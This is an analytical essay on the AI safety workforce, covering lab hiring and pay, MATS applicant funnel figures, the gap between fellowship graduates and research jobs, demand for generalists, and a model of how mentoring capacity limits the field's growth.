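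Some of the growth also comes from relabelling. Authors have more reason to mention safety in an abstract now that reviewers, employers and funders care about it, and a classifier that reads only the title and abstract will pick up the change in wording. It might class a robustness project written up in 2019 as reliability and the same project written up in 2026 as safety. Nobody has measured how often this happens. One way to check would be to remove any mention of safety from the full text of a sample of papers from each year and ask people to classify the work.

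The low starting point also exaggerates the growth rate. The classifier found only nine safety papers in 2019, and if it had missed another nine, the share would have grown by about 46 per cent a year instead of 60. The rate must also fall soon, because at 60 per cent a year every paper at these conferences would be a safety paper by about 2031.

In the same data, the ratio of other papers to safety papers narrowed while the absolute gap widened. The percentages imply about 3,000 accepted papers in 2019 and 12,000 at the two conferences held so far in 2026. There were about 330 other papers for each safety paper in 2019 and about 11 in 2026. But other papers outnumbered safety papers by about 3,000 in 2019 and by about 10,000 in 2026. Whether safety appears to be catching up therefore depends on whether one quotes the ratio or the difference.

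The most useful measure depends on what safety work involves. If each new capability needs its own tests and safeguards, the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers is more useful, because the safety workload grows with capabilities research. If safety consists mainly of a few hard problems that someone has to solve once, the absolute number of good safety researchers matters more, and the number of capabilities researchers matters mostly because it affects how much time is left. The difference between the two totals has no obvious use in either case.

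Papers also leave out much of the capabilities work that worries people in AI safety. Researchers at frontier labs keep many of their methods secret, so a lab could double its capabilities staff without publishing any more conference papers. Capabilities research is therefore quite likely growing faster than safety research in and around the frontier labs, while safety research is growing faster in published academic work. The claim that safety is falling behind is fairly well supported when it compares lab research staff with dedicated safety organisations, but it has little support when applied to all AI researchers.

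### What drives the labs' hiring

Labs hire quickly because they have the money and expect more. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Over the 12 months to September 2026, it earned more than $6.6 million per employee. It can afford to hire as fast as it can absorb new staff. OpenAI has relied more on investors. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026), and it later announced $110 billion in new investment (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026).

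More computing power also raises the demand for researchers, because a lab that can run more experiments has useful work for more people. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, nearly three times the $3.2 billion it spent on personnel. Headcounts therefore understate the difference in resources between a frontier lab and a small nonprofit, even before counting the AI systems that now do some of the research.

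Todd also argues that each improvement in training methods makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress needs an exponentially growing research workforce. If so, some of the labs' hiring only maintains their current pace. Doubling a lab's researchers will not double its rate of progress, and the ratio of researchers in the two fields would overstate how quickly safety is losing ground. But safety problems may also get harder as researchers solve the easy ones, in which case a slowly growing safety field could make discoveries more slowly over time.

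Hiring could also slow for financial reasons. Heninger expected no hard limit on the number of people the labs could recruit before 2033, but thought they might run short of capital much sooner unless revenue grew quickly. Todd expected the research workforce to grow more slowly in the early 2030s as the pool of talent ran out. Safety's relative position could therefore improve without any new training programme, because the labs would be growing more slowly.

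The labs' advantage is most visible in pay. Anthropic's personnel costs reached $1.7 billion in one quarter, or $107,000 per worker each month, which is about $1.3 million a year (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent about £2.3 million on each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Much of this pay is in shares. When Anthropic set the price for its stock market listing, the shares tied to employees' options and stock awards were worth about $43.9 million per worker (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*). This average doesn't subtract what employees must pay to exercise their options, and a few early employees with very large holdings could account for much of it.

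These averages cover everyone from salespeople to senior scientists, including the labs' own safety researchers, so they don't show that capabilities work pays better than safety work inside a lab. The visible gap is between the labs and everyone else. A MATS fellow's stipend would come to about $83,000 over a full year, about a fifteenth of Anthropic's average cost per employee, though a trainee's stipend is a poor comparison for the cost of an experienced employee. Many people accept lower pay to work on problems they care about, but a nonprofit that trains a good researcher still has to compete with the labs, including their safety teams, to keep them, and it can't match their pay. FAR.AI's funding for a year, about $30 million, would cover less than two days of Anthropic's personnel costs.

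## Finding where entrants are lost between a first course and a job

Safety organisations that can't outbid the labs need to keep most of the people who already want to join them. They can see where they lose people by laying the pipeline out as a funnel, a table with one row for each step from first course to first job. Each row gives the number of people who reach that step and the share who go on to the next.

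The step with the lowest pass rate isn't always the one to widen, because it may mostly turn away people who could not do the work. The number who get through a step is:

number admitted = the smaller of Q and P

If a step has more qualified candidates than places, adding places would help. If it has more places than qualified candidates, new places would stay empty, and organisers should look at preparation, recruitment or their own standards. The main bottleneck is the step that holds back the most people who were good enough to continue.

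### One programme's funnel

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives unusually complete figures for the summer 2026 fellowship. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short and scored the others on research, technical and soft skills. High scorers then applied to particular mentors, who tested or interviewed some of them and ranked the ones they wanted.

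| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Scored high enough to apply to mentors | 804 | 40% |
| Reached a work test or interview | 519 | 65% |
| Appeared on a mentor's ranked list | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

The scoring removed the most people, 1,187, and the mentors' rankings had the lowest pass rate, but neither figure measures how many suitable people MATS lost. The 63 people whom mentors ranked but MATS put on a waiting list are better evidence. If all 63 were good enough, Q was at least 189, compared with a P of 126, so MATS could have run a round 50% larger using only people its mentors had ranked. But mentors may have listed some of the 63 only as reserves.

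MATS probably turned away some good candidates earlier too. Mentors almost never ranked the lowest scorers they saw, so people just below the cut would probably have fared no better with them. But being chosen by a mentor is not the same as doing good research. MATS (2026) compared applications from earlier rounds with the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows. The applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the round. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not who did well. The link with ratings is weak partly because only successful applicants have ratings, and they are more alike than the whole pool. Even so, a rejection from MATS is fairly weak evidence that someone can't do research.

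### How fast applications are growing

Ryan Kidd, of MATS, wrote in late 2025 that fellowship applications were growing 1.8-fold a year and "deployed research talent" only 1.25-fold. If both rates held, the number of applicants per new researcher would double in under two years. Kidd didn't define deployed talent, and MATS's later figures don't support the 1.8-fold rate. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) lists completed applications for five successive rounds: 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210. The rounds span two years, so applications grew about 1.37-fold a year on average.

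Even that may be too high. According to Kidd, MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, or about 7 per cent counting only people who completed every stage of the 2025 application. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows, so the 4.3 per cent rate implies that roughly 2,300 people started an application, slightly more than applied in summer 2026. The 1,454 for 2025 seems to leave out people who gave up partway, while the 2026 total includes everyone who submitted the first form. Much of the latest jump could therefore come from a change in what MATS counted. For the same reason, the 5.7 per cent offer rate in 2026 could be a rise from 4.3 per cent or a fall from about 7 per cent.

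The evidence that applicants far outnumber places is much better than the evidence that this surplus is growing quickly. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Pivotal, a London fellowship, typically accepts about 3 per cent, even though it expanded from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. MATS has also expanded as planned. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 places, and MATS (2026) then invited applications for an autumn round.

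### Where the graduates could go

More fellowship places help only if there is work afterwards. The 2,000 to 2,500 people whom Kairos and Constellation expected to finish research fellowships in 2026 are about twice McAleese's count of the whole field. A rough estimate of the jobs available is:

openings per year = N × (g + l)

N is the size of the field, g is its yearly growth rate and l is the share of people who leave each year. If the field had McAleese's 1,100 FTEs, grew by 25 per cent and lost 10 per cent of its people, it would have 385 openings. A field of 3,000, the top of the range that BlueDot's chief executive gave, would have 1,050. There would be two to six fellows for each opening, and some openings would not be for researchers. The 10 per cent is a guess, but doubling it would still leave more fellows than openings.

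Job advertisements lead to a similar conclusion. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Żurek, 2026) analysed three years of AI safety and security vacancies from the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. The board's staff had marked 1,571 of them as needing research skills, or about 520 a year, so the fellows of 2026 would outnumber a year's research vacancies by four or five to one. As with the labs, advertisements are only a rough guide to hiring, and the board misses jobs that organisations fill privately. The number of AI listings has also grown unevenly, rising through 2023, levelling off in 2024 and reaching a record in January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025).

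Many of these jobs are out of reach for someone who has just finished a fellowship. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, which examined 69 vacancies at eight safety organisations, found far more senior titles than entry-level ones. Only 11 of the advertisements gave a minimum for experience, and the median minimum was four years.

The total of 2,000 to 2,500 also overstates the number of people looking for work. Kairos and Constellation attributed it to about 20 fellowships, an average of 100 to 125 people each, which is as many as a full MATS round. Most fellowships are much smaller, so the total probably includes large part-time programmes. SPAR alone took about 300 people in one round in 2025. Someone who does SPAR in spring and MATS in autumn is counted twice, and many participants go back to a degree. Even if only half the total were separate people who wanted jobs, there would still be about two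 for every research vacancy.

Many graduates of the most selective programmes go on to work in AI safety. MATS reports that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and Anthropic hired over 35 per cent of its past fellows for full-time safety work. Little information is available about graduates of the other programmes, who are the majority.

### Repeat applicants and empty places

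These figures suggest that the field is more short of places and jobs than of interested juniors. The first of two reasons to doubt this is that the same people apply repeatedly. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant to several fellowships in one season recorded spending 22 hours on MATS alone, and recommended polishing the MATS form because other programmes ask similar questions. A person who reuses those answers is counted in the applicant total of each programme they apply to.

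A single fellowship's acceptance rate makes entry look harder than it is, because people can apply to several. If someone applies to four fellowships that each accept 3 per cent, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11 per cent. But the decisions aren't independent. The strongest applicants get several offers, so most people's chances are lower.

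People also reapply to the same programme. About 26 per cent of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026). Mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2 per cent of first-time applicants. The rate was also higher for returning applicants among people who applied to mentors in the empirical track, at 25.9 per cent compared with 14.6 per cent. Presumably some returning applicants had improved, while others had been good enough the first time. MATS didn't record which round they had previously applied to or how far they had got, so its data can't show how many were in each group. If many had been good enough before, the programme delayed capable people by at least one round.

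The second reason for doubt is that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports this from its author's unpublished research. Adding places to these programmes would achieve nothing, because their organisers already think they have more places than good candidates. But the organisers could be wrong, because a programme with thousands of applications can spend only a few minutes on each.

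It would be wasteful for some programmes to leave places empty while others turn away applicants they would have liked to take. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) proposes that programmes refer these near misses directly to each other, but expresses doubt that they would trust each other's judgement enough to accept referrals. Programmes could test this with little effort by starting with a group like the 63 people on MATS's waiting list. The paper also collected rejection letters from about 20 organisations. Almost all told applicants to reapply, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, whose courses many applicants to advanced fellowships have already taken. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps, did better. It has seven versions of its letter, puts near misses on a waiting list and encourages overqualified applicants to teach.

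Repeat applications and unfilled places weaken the case for expanding fellowships, but they have little bearing on the shortage of jobs. Kairos and Constellation reported that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants. If that is typical, getting a first research job is the hardest step for people who want to be researchers, partly because organisations lack senior staff to supervise them.

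### Which researchers employers want

Graduates can also struggle because they have the wrong strengths for the jobs on offer. yams, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, reported on 31 interviews that MATS held in early 2024 with researchers, organisation leaders, funders and policy experts. They sorted people into three types:

- Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one.
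- Connectors link theory with experiments and open new research agendas.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but are best at managing people and projects and communicating results.

Different employers wanted different types:

| Employer | First preference | Second preference |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs' safety teams | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
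| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

The labs had long lists of experiments waiting for someone to run them. The founder of a small organisation was usually a Connector who wanted help with their own ideas. As these organisations approached 20 staff, they began to need Amplifiers to manage everyone. Universities also mainly wanted Iterators, but valued Connectors more than the labs and small organisations did.

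MATS and similar programmes had many applicants who hoped to become Connectors, but few employers wanted one without a strong record. One interviewee said that there were plenty of "idea guys" but their ideas often weren't very good. A newcomer who wants a job soon would do better to show that they can run experiments. They can develop their own agenda later.

Connectors may still matter just as much. An organisation can want more people for its current agenda even if the field badly needs a new agenda, and a survey of employers will mostly reflect what the organisations want. yams and colleagues thought that Connectors take a long time to develop and that experts can identify them reliably only by talking with them over several weeks, and no employer has much reason to pay for that. The interviews were also anonymous, and MATS published a summary of the consensus instead of counting answers,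 so readers can't tell how many people disagreed.

The job advertisements also show a need for information security staff, which most training programmes ignore. At the AI labs, 49 per cent of the listings that Żurek analysed called for information security, compared with 37 per cent for research. Labs need security staff partly to stop people stealing their models. Żurek found strong demand for outreach skills at nonprofits (21 per cent of listings) but little elsewhere. 80,000 Hours listed the jobs its staff thought most useful for reducing risk, so these percentages don't cover everything the labs were hiring for.

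### Whether generalists are scarcer than researchers

After talking to about 30 senior leaders, Kairos and Constellation argued in April 2026 that the field's hardest jobs to fill are not in research. The leaders wanted programme managers, chiefs of staff, recruiters, grantmakers, communications staff and founders. Kairos and Constellation called most of these people generalists. They counted about seven fellowships for non-research work, with around 300 fellows in 2026. An advertisement for a non-research job might draw hundreds of applicants, but often no more than five met the core requirements.

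In Żurek's data, 1,061 vacancies over three years called for operations or management skills, or about 350 a year. That is slightly more than one vacancy for each non-research fellow, while research has four or five fellows for each vacancy. The comparison is rough because some management jobs also needed research skills and some generalist jobs were labelled neither operations nor management. But it fits the claim that generalists are scarcer relative to demand, even though there are more research jobs.

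Not all generalists need a fellowship, however, because ordinary employers train many managers and administrators. yams and colleagues thought Amplifiers were in good supply outside the field and that organisations often successfully hired people with little exposure to AI safety for these roles. Kairos and Constellation agreed about finance and law, but thought staff who run programmes needed to understand the field well enough to spot good opportunities. They had an interest in the argument, because they were announcing a three-month residency for 15 to 30 generalists. They argued that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that generalists are worth more.

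Christopher Clay made a similar case in 2025, after six months of unsuccessful fellowship applications. By his count, only three of more than 20 full-time fellowships were for non-researchers, and none of those accepted more than 2 per cent of applicants. Clay argued that the pipeline selects people for research and then moves some of them into management or advocacy, where they use their second-best skills. He added that someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might have been exceptional at advocacy. He also thought employers favoured former research fellows because a fellowship shows commitment to the mission. An employer might, for example, prefer a MATS graduate who became a research manager to a technology company manager who discovered AI safety in mid-career.

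One experienced hiring manager would choose the MATS graduate, but for a different reason. He had trained technical people to be adequate managers, but he didn't think he could train the other candidate to make good technical decisions. He set a low bar for commitment and had hired several people who looked less committed than either candidate. He conceded that MATS graduates benefit from a credential he recognises. He had hired four less conventional people and thought he might have passed over two or three of them if the person reading their applications had not noticed what made them stand out. A former civil servant agreed that technical skills are harder to add later. He had taught mathematics to non-technical staff at a charity, and all of them dropped out.

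These replies are convincing for people who manage researchers, but less so for a head of operations or a policy director. Of the 349 leadership vacancies in Żurek's data, 80,000 Hours labelled 52 per cent as needing management skills and only 9 per cent as needing research skills. It labels only the main skills for each job, so many of these posts may still have needed some technical knowledge. Even so, requiring a research background for all of them would rule out most of the people who have run large organisations.

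### Creating more jobs

New organisations are one source of jobs. Kidd argued in 2025 that the field undervalues founders, who have less status and often less pay than researchers, and that it needs many more founders to grow between 10 and 100 times in eight years. Tenfold growth in that time requires 33 per cent a year, while the 25 per cent a year that Kidd reported would give only a sixfold increase. He acknowledged a conflict of interest because he leads a growing organisation.

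Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that people should usually get experience in the field before founding an organisation. Founders must keep judging which work is worth doing, without a mentor and often without clear feedback when they are wrong. Nanda struggled to think of a successful safety organisation without at least one very experienced co-founder. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, may be an exception, since the only experienced early member readers named was its head of operations. Kidd answered that people learn to found organisations by doing it, and that many useful ones, such as advocacy groups, don't need founders with research skills. Other critics replied that advocates need to understand the field too.

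The disagreement depends partly on how much harm a weak organisation does. Starting more organisations is worthwhile if the weak ones merely close after a year, but it may not be if they take scarce senior staff and lead juniors into unproductive work. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo, thought that joining an existing organisation was normally wiser, but that the field's situation was unusual enough to justify more new ones. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, and its guess is that people start at most a few tens of safety organisations a year. The active technical organisations in McAleese's data averaged nine FTEs, so giving 500 more graduates jobs at new ones would take about 55 organisations of that size.

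Existing teams can add jobs without finding new founders. If each of the 67 active technical organisations McAleese counted hired three more juniors, there would be about 200 new posts. Judging by the 2024 interviews, this is difficult because organisations need more managers just as they become large enough to hire several people at once. A good head of operations could therefore enable an organisation to hire several researchers, which is perhaps the best argument for training generalists even if the aim is more research.

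More grantmakers could help both new and existing organisations. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and they leave promising proposals unfunded because they lack time to assess them. If a research post costs $200,000 a year, a new grantmaker who found good uses for an extra $5 million a year would fund 25 posts. This works only if the money is available and a shortage of assessors is what keeps it from being spent. Some funders are already hiring: Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled. People disagree about whether juniors can do this job. 80,000 Hours advises becoming an expert in a field first, but one grantmaker at Coefficient Giving wrote that even junior colleagues could help develop its strategy.

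Recruiting experienced people from other fields could supply the managers and grantmakers who create jobs. Organisations such as Successif and High Impact Professionals advise people making this move. There seem to be suitable candidates outside the usual networks. 80,000 Hours (2026) reported that roughly half the people hired in searches it ran had never been in its database, though some may already have been well known to the employer.

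Hiring practices put some of these people off. In a set of interviews from 2026, one senior professional described an eight-stage process that took eight months, for a job managing a small team. Seven of the 18 experienced people interviewed had reached a point where continuing to try no longer felt sustainable. Most of them had volunteered after reading an earlier article about the problem, so people with bad experiences may be overrepresented. Several interviewees also described employers' screening questions about which events and programmes candidates had attended, which tested whether they knew the AI safety community. Someone with 20 years in government who was able to do the job could easily fail such a test.

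People disagree about how much these recruits need to learn. Some employers thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, but a former organiser of a national AI safety group doubted this was possible without a lot of individual mentoring. If he is right, hiring these recruits would take up some of the senior staff time it was meant to free. An employer could test this by running a paid trial of a few weeks and recording how many hours of help each recruit needed.

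## Working out how many juniors the senior researchers can train

A junior's first research job usually depends on a senior colleague having time to supervise. The number of juniors each senior can take on therefore limits how fast the field can grow, but there seems to be no reliable estimate of this number. The best evidence comes from interviews with employers, mentors' descriptions of their own weeks, and research on doctoral supervision.

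### What employers say about supervision

John Teichman conducted the 23 MATS interviews in late 2025. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included frontier labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. The typical interviewee was a founder, a hiring manager or the leader of a team or programme.

According to the interviewees, senior researchers can supervise so few juniors well that organisations hire only people who need little guidance. Because a bad hire would waste scarce supervision, employers rely mostly on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a colleague they trust. They learn more from these than from credentials, interviews or publications. Fellowships matter to employers largely because they let a trusted researcher watch a junior work for several months.

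If this is right, the shortage sustains itself, because people who never get a first job never become senior enough to supervise anyone.

However, these are impressions gathered by MATS, which runs a training programme, and it gave no figure for how many juniors are too many. Employers may also hire experienced people simply because an organisation with dozens of qualified applicants will usually pick the most experienced, whether or not it has time to train the others.

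Someone asked on the EA Forum why mentoring programmes in effective altruism, a movement that helped to popularise AI safety, offer less mentoring than similarly selective graduate schools. Abby Hoskin answered in August 2023, in *What's causing mentorship bottlenecks?*, that fields like AI safety are young and have few established people. Universities, by contrast, have had generations to accumulate professors.

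### How many hours a junior needs

MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor. Most mentors who give a figure in *Autumn 2026*, MATS's description of that round's projects, promise 30 minutes to an hour. One biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week and will not debug code. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center get at least an hour, and two or three hours are not uncommon.

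A mentor who meets a fellow for an hour a week spends 12 hours in meetings over a 12-week fellowship. Supervising a four-year doctorate at the same rate, for 48 weeks a year, takes about 190 hours, as much as 16 fellowships. The same researcher could easily have room for two fellows but not for a permanent junior colleague. Outside meetings, mentors also answer messages, comment on drafts and help to choose the project.

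Some people supervise far more juniors than most. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. According to his MATS profile, *Neel Nanda*, he has spent "far too much time" mentoring them and would like to take on more. He meets each pair of fellows for an hour and a half a week, so eight fellows take six hours a week. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he discussed how mentoring nine people at once had helped him.

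Managers at the labs may supervise even more people. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, Kidd said some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 direct reports. He believed one person in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Meeting each of 18 people for an hour a week would take nearly half of a 40-hour week, so a manager with that many probably can't help much with each project. Managing that many people works only if they are already fairly independent, which may be why the labs want recruits who can soon manage others.

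Only some of the time spent mentoring juniors is taken from research. One researcher argued on the EA Forum that many people can do only two to five hours of concentrated work a day, so mentoring can fill time they wouldn't have spent on research. This is convincing for a weekly meeting or two, but less so for checking a junior's experimental design, which also takes concentration. MATS points out that mentors also get help with their research and practice in supervising. A Nature article on doctoral supervision (2025) argued that short, regular check-ins save time later by catching small problems early. A junior who can already run experiments may therefore save a mentor about as much time as they take, but for many months a beginner probably takes more time than they save.

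### What happens when supervisors take on more people

The best data on supervision load come from other sciences. In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) linked a crowdsourced record of who trained whom to the publications of 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. For each trainee, they counted everyone the same supervisor trained in the five years before and after that trainee graduated. The quarter of trainees with the highest counts came from "big groups" and the quarter with the lowest from "small groups". A trainee "survived" in academia if they went on to train at least one person within 25 years.

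This definition is useful because a field's growth depends on how many juniors eventually train others. In the 1990s, trainees from big groups were 30 to 40 per cent less likely to survive than those from small groups. The later journal version of the study used more data, and Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers* reports a gap of 38 to 48 per cent between the 1980s and 1995. The gap remained when Xing and colleagues compared trainees who were similar in other ways, such as how much they published early on. Trainees whose supervisors published a lot were also less likely to survive.

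In the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025), Roberta Sinatra, one of the researchers, suggested that trainees in big groups may have to compete for their supervisor's time. This fits the finding that, within big groups, trainees who stayed in academia had written more papers with their supervisor than those who dropped out. But supervisors may write more papers with their strongest students, and nobody measured supervision hours. Big groups may also send more people into industry, where they count as dropouts even if they keep publishing. Trainees from big groups who stayed in academia went on to train more people and collect more citations than their counterparts from small groups, which could reflect better resources or harsher selection.

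Even if the effect is causal, big groups can produce more supervisors in total. Suppose one supervisor trains five people and another trains ten, who are each 40 per cent less likely to become supervisors themselves. The second supervisor still produces 20 per cent more future supervisors, but needs twice as many trainees.

MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* compares mentors' ratings of AI safety fellows over four rounds, during which the programme grew. The average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. However, MATS had about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows in 2026, so few mentors can have had a heavy load, and the ratings don't test whether heavier loads make mentoring worse. The ratings are also crude, because MATS found that mentors' scores for separate qualities, such as domain skill and research execution, mostly reflected one overall impression. MATS was also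 choosing from a larger pool of applicants, which should have raised the ratings if mentoring had stayed equally good and mentors' standards hadn't changed. One critic on LessWrong thought the typical fellow had clearly got worse, because many could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival.

### Why senior researchers write little teaching material

Written material could let a senior researcher train many more juniors in the same amount of time. A commenter on the EA Forum, answering the question *What are some bottlenecks in AI safety?*, listed "Mentorship time of senior researchers" first, then exercises, a textbook and seminars "to upskill junior researchers without using so much of senior researchers' time". This is only one person's list, and ARENA's curriculum already fills part of the gap, but senior researchers have several reasons to leave producing such material to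 others.

Someone who writes training exercises gives up research time, and other organisations get most of the benefit. Suppose someone spends 200 hours writing exercises that save an hour of senior time for each of 1,000 learners. The field gains 800 hours, but the author's employer loses 200 hours of research and may hire only a few of the learners. An employer that raises money for its own research has little reason to approve this. Mentoring also benefits other organisations. By August 2025, seven of Nanda's former fellows were doing interpretability research at frontier labs, not all of them on his team. But a mentor at least gets help with a project.

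Researchers also advance their careers more by doing research than by teaching. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that training programmes have lower status than the research organisations they helped to build. Writing a good set of exercises probably earns little status too, because employers look for papers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that some safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to write even papers, because of the time it takes. They have still less reason to write for beginners, who may need years to become useful.

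Teaching material also goes out of date quickly. Nanda's guide to entering interpretability recommends particular AI models to study "as of early Sept 2025", and he expected its section on learning with AI tools to date fast. By December he had added links to posts about a changed approach to the research itself. Linear algebra and experimental design change much less, so writers could spend less time on updates by keeping these topics separate from advice about tools.

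Nanda's guide shows that some busy researchers write anyway. The reasons above are mostly inferred from incentives, so it would be worth asking senior researchers which matters most. If the main obstacle is the hours their employer would lose, a grant could pay for them. A grant wouldn't help much if the researcher expects the material to be obsolete within a year.

### A model of how fast the field can grow

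The long-run growth of the field depends on how many juniors become able to supervise others. A simple model of this needs three inputs:

- k is the number of future seniors that each senior starts training per year. Juniors who will never become senior don't count.
- T is the number of years between starting training and becoming senior.
- d is the yearly rate at which seniors leave the field.

People who become senior this year started training T years ago, when there were fewer seniors to train them. If the field grows steadily at rate g, the number of seniors back then was e^(−gT) times today's number. Each of them started training k future seniors that year. The number of new seniors this year, for each current senior, is therefore k·e^(−gT). These arrivals have to replace the people who leave and also provide the growth:

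g + d = k·e^(−gT)

The rate g compounds continuously, so growth over a full year is e^g − 1. No simple formula gives g, but a spreadsheet can find it by trying values until the two sides of the equation match.

In a starting case, each senior takes on one junior a year and 36 per cent of juniors become senior, so k is 0.36. Training takes four years, and about 5 per cent of seniors leave each year, so d is 0.05. All of these numbers are guesses. The two sides of the equation are nearly equal when g = 0.149, with 0.199 on the left and 0.198 on the right, so the field grows by about 16 per cent a year.

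The model also gives the average number of juniors whom each senior supervises at any time:

juniors per senior = j × (1 − e^(−gT)) / g

Here j is the number of juniors each senior takes on per year, including those who will never become senior. We assume every junior stays for the full training period. In the starting case, each senior has about three juniors at a time on average. A full group would be four, but many seniors in a growing field are new and have not yet built one up.

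| Case | k | T | Growth per year | Juniors per senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.36 | 4 | 16% | 3.0 |
| Half as many seniors leave | 0.36 | 4 | 18% | 2.9 |
| Training takes half as long | 0.36 | 2 | 21% | 1.7 |
| Seniors take on twice as many juniors | 0.72 | 4 | 26% | 5.2 |
| Twice the share of juniors become senior | 0.72 | 4 | 26% | 2.6 |
| Training takes half as long and seniors fill the freed places | 0.74 | 2 | 39% | 3.0 |
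| Growth of 35%, with four years' training | 1.16 | 4 | 35% | 7.5 |
| Growth of 35%, with two years' training | 0.64 | 2 | 35% | 2.7 |

The last two rows show what it would take to grow by 35 per cent a year, the middle of the informal estimate for capabilities research. Each senior would have to supervise seven or eight juniors at once if training takes four years, but fewer than three if it takes two, which is fewer than in the starting case.

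Raising k increases growth more than any other single change. Doubling it adds about ten percentage points, compared with five for halving the training time. With k at 0.36, even instant training would produce growth of only about 36 per cent. But this comparison treats k and training time as independent, and they may not be. Halving the training time frees up places sooner, and if seniors fill them, k roughly doubles as well and growth reaches 39 per cent.

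Whether seniors can fill those places depends on what limits the number of juniors they can train. If a senior can keep track of only three juniors at a time, faster training is extremely valuable. If each junior needs a fixed total of, say, 190 senior hours, fitting those hours into two years frees no time, and growth stays at 21 per cent. Training organisers should therefore count the senior hours they use for each junior who eventually becomes senior, as well as the length of the programme.

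Taking on more juniors has a similar drawback. If doubling the number of juniors cut the share who become senior by 40 per cent, as the doctoral data might suggest, k would rise only to 0.43 and growth to 18 per cent. Seniors would supervise nearly twice as many people for about two more percentage points of growth. Choosing or supporting juniors better would avoid this problem because it raises k without adding to anyone's workload.

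Keeping seniors in the field has a smaller but not negligible effect on long-run growth. If d were 0.10, growth would fall to 13 per cent. Retention also works immediately, whereas an extra junior who starts in 2027 won't become senior until 2031 if training takes four years. Recruiting people who are already senior in other fields works just as quickly. If such recruits added 10 per cent to the number of seniors each year, growth in the starting case would rise from 16 to 23 per cent.

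There is little evidence on the values of k and T. By August 2025, Nanda had mentored 50 juniors in three years. Two of his former fellows led research teams at the UK's AI Security Institute, and a third, Arthur Conmy, led one at Google DeepMind. So some people can lead a team within about three years, and one mentor can help produce at least one leader a year. But Nanda chooses from a very large pool, and Conmy had already written several good papers before joining him. A typical senior's k must be far lower, especially since many seniors don't mentor.

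The model also helps explain how fellowships can outgrow the job market. Suppose 150 of the 604 technical researchers in McAleese's count are senior. In the starting case, they would supervise about 450 juniors at a time and take on 150 new ones a year. If they used the same 450 places for 12-week fellowships, they would train 1,350 people a year in three rounds. The field can therefore have enough supervisors for a large fellowship system but far too few to keep training its graduates.

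### Whether mentors are really what is scarce

The number of people who want to mentor is the strongest evidence against the claim that senior time is the limit. For the winter 2024–25 round of MATS, 87 people applied to mentor and together wanted 223 fellows, but MATS had planned for 80. For the following summer, 115 people applied to mentor. According to Kidd, MATS accepted every mentor applicant in summer 2022 but only 27 per cent in winter 2026.

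These applications are growing quickly, but the exact rate is unclear. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, published in late 2025, Kidd put it at 2.2-fold a year, but a few weeks later he told The Cognitive Revolution it was perhaps 1.5-fold. The rise from 87 to 115 in half a year works out to about 1.7-fold a year. All three rates are well above any estimate of the safety field's growth. Some of the increase may be due to advertising, which MATS had only recently started.

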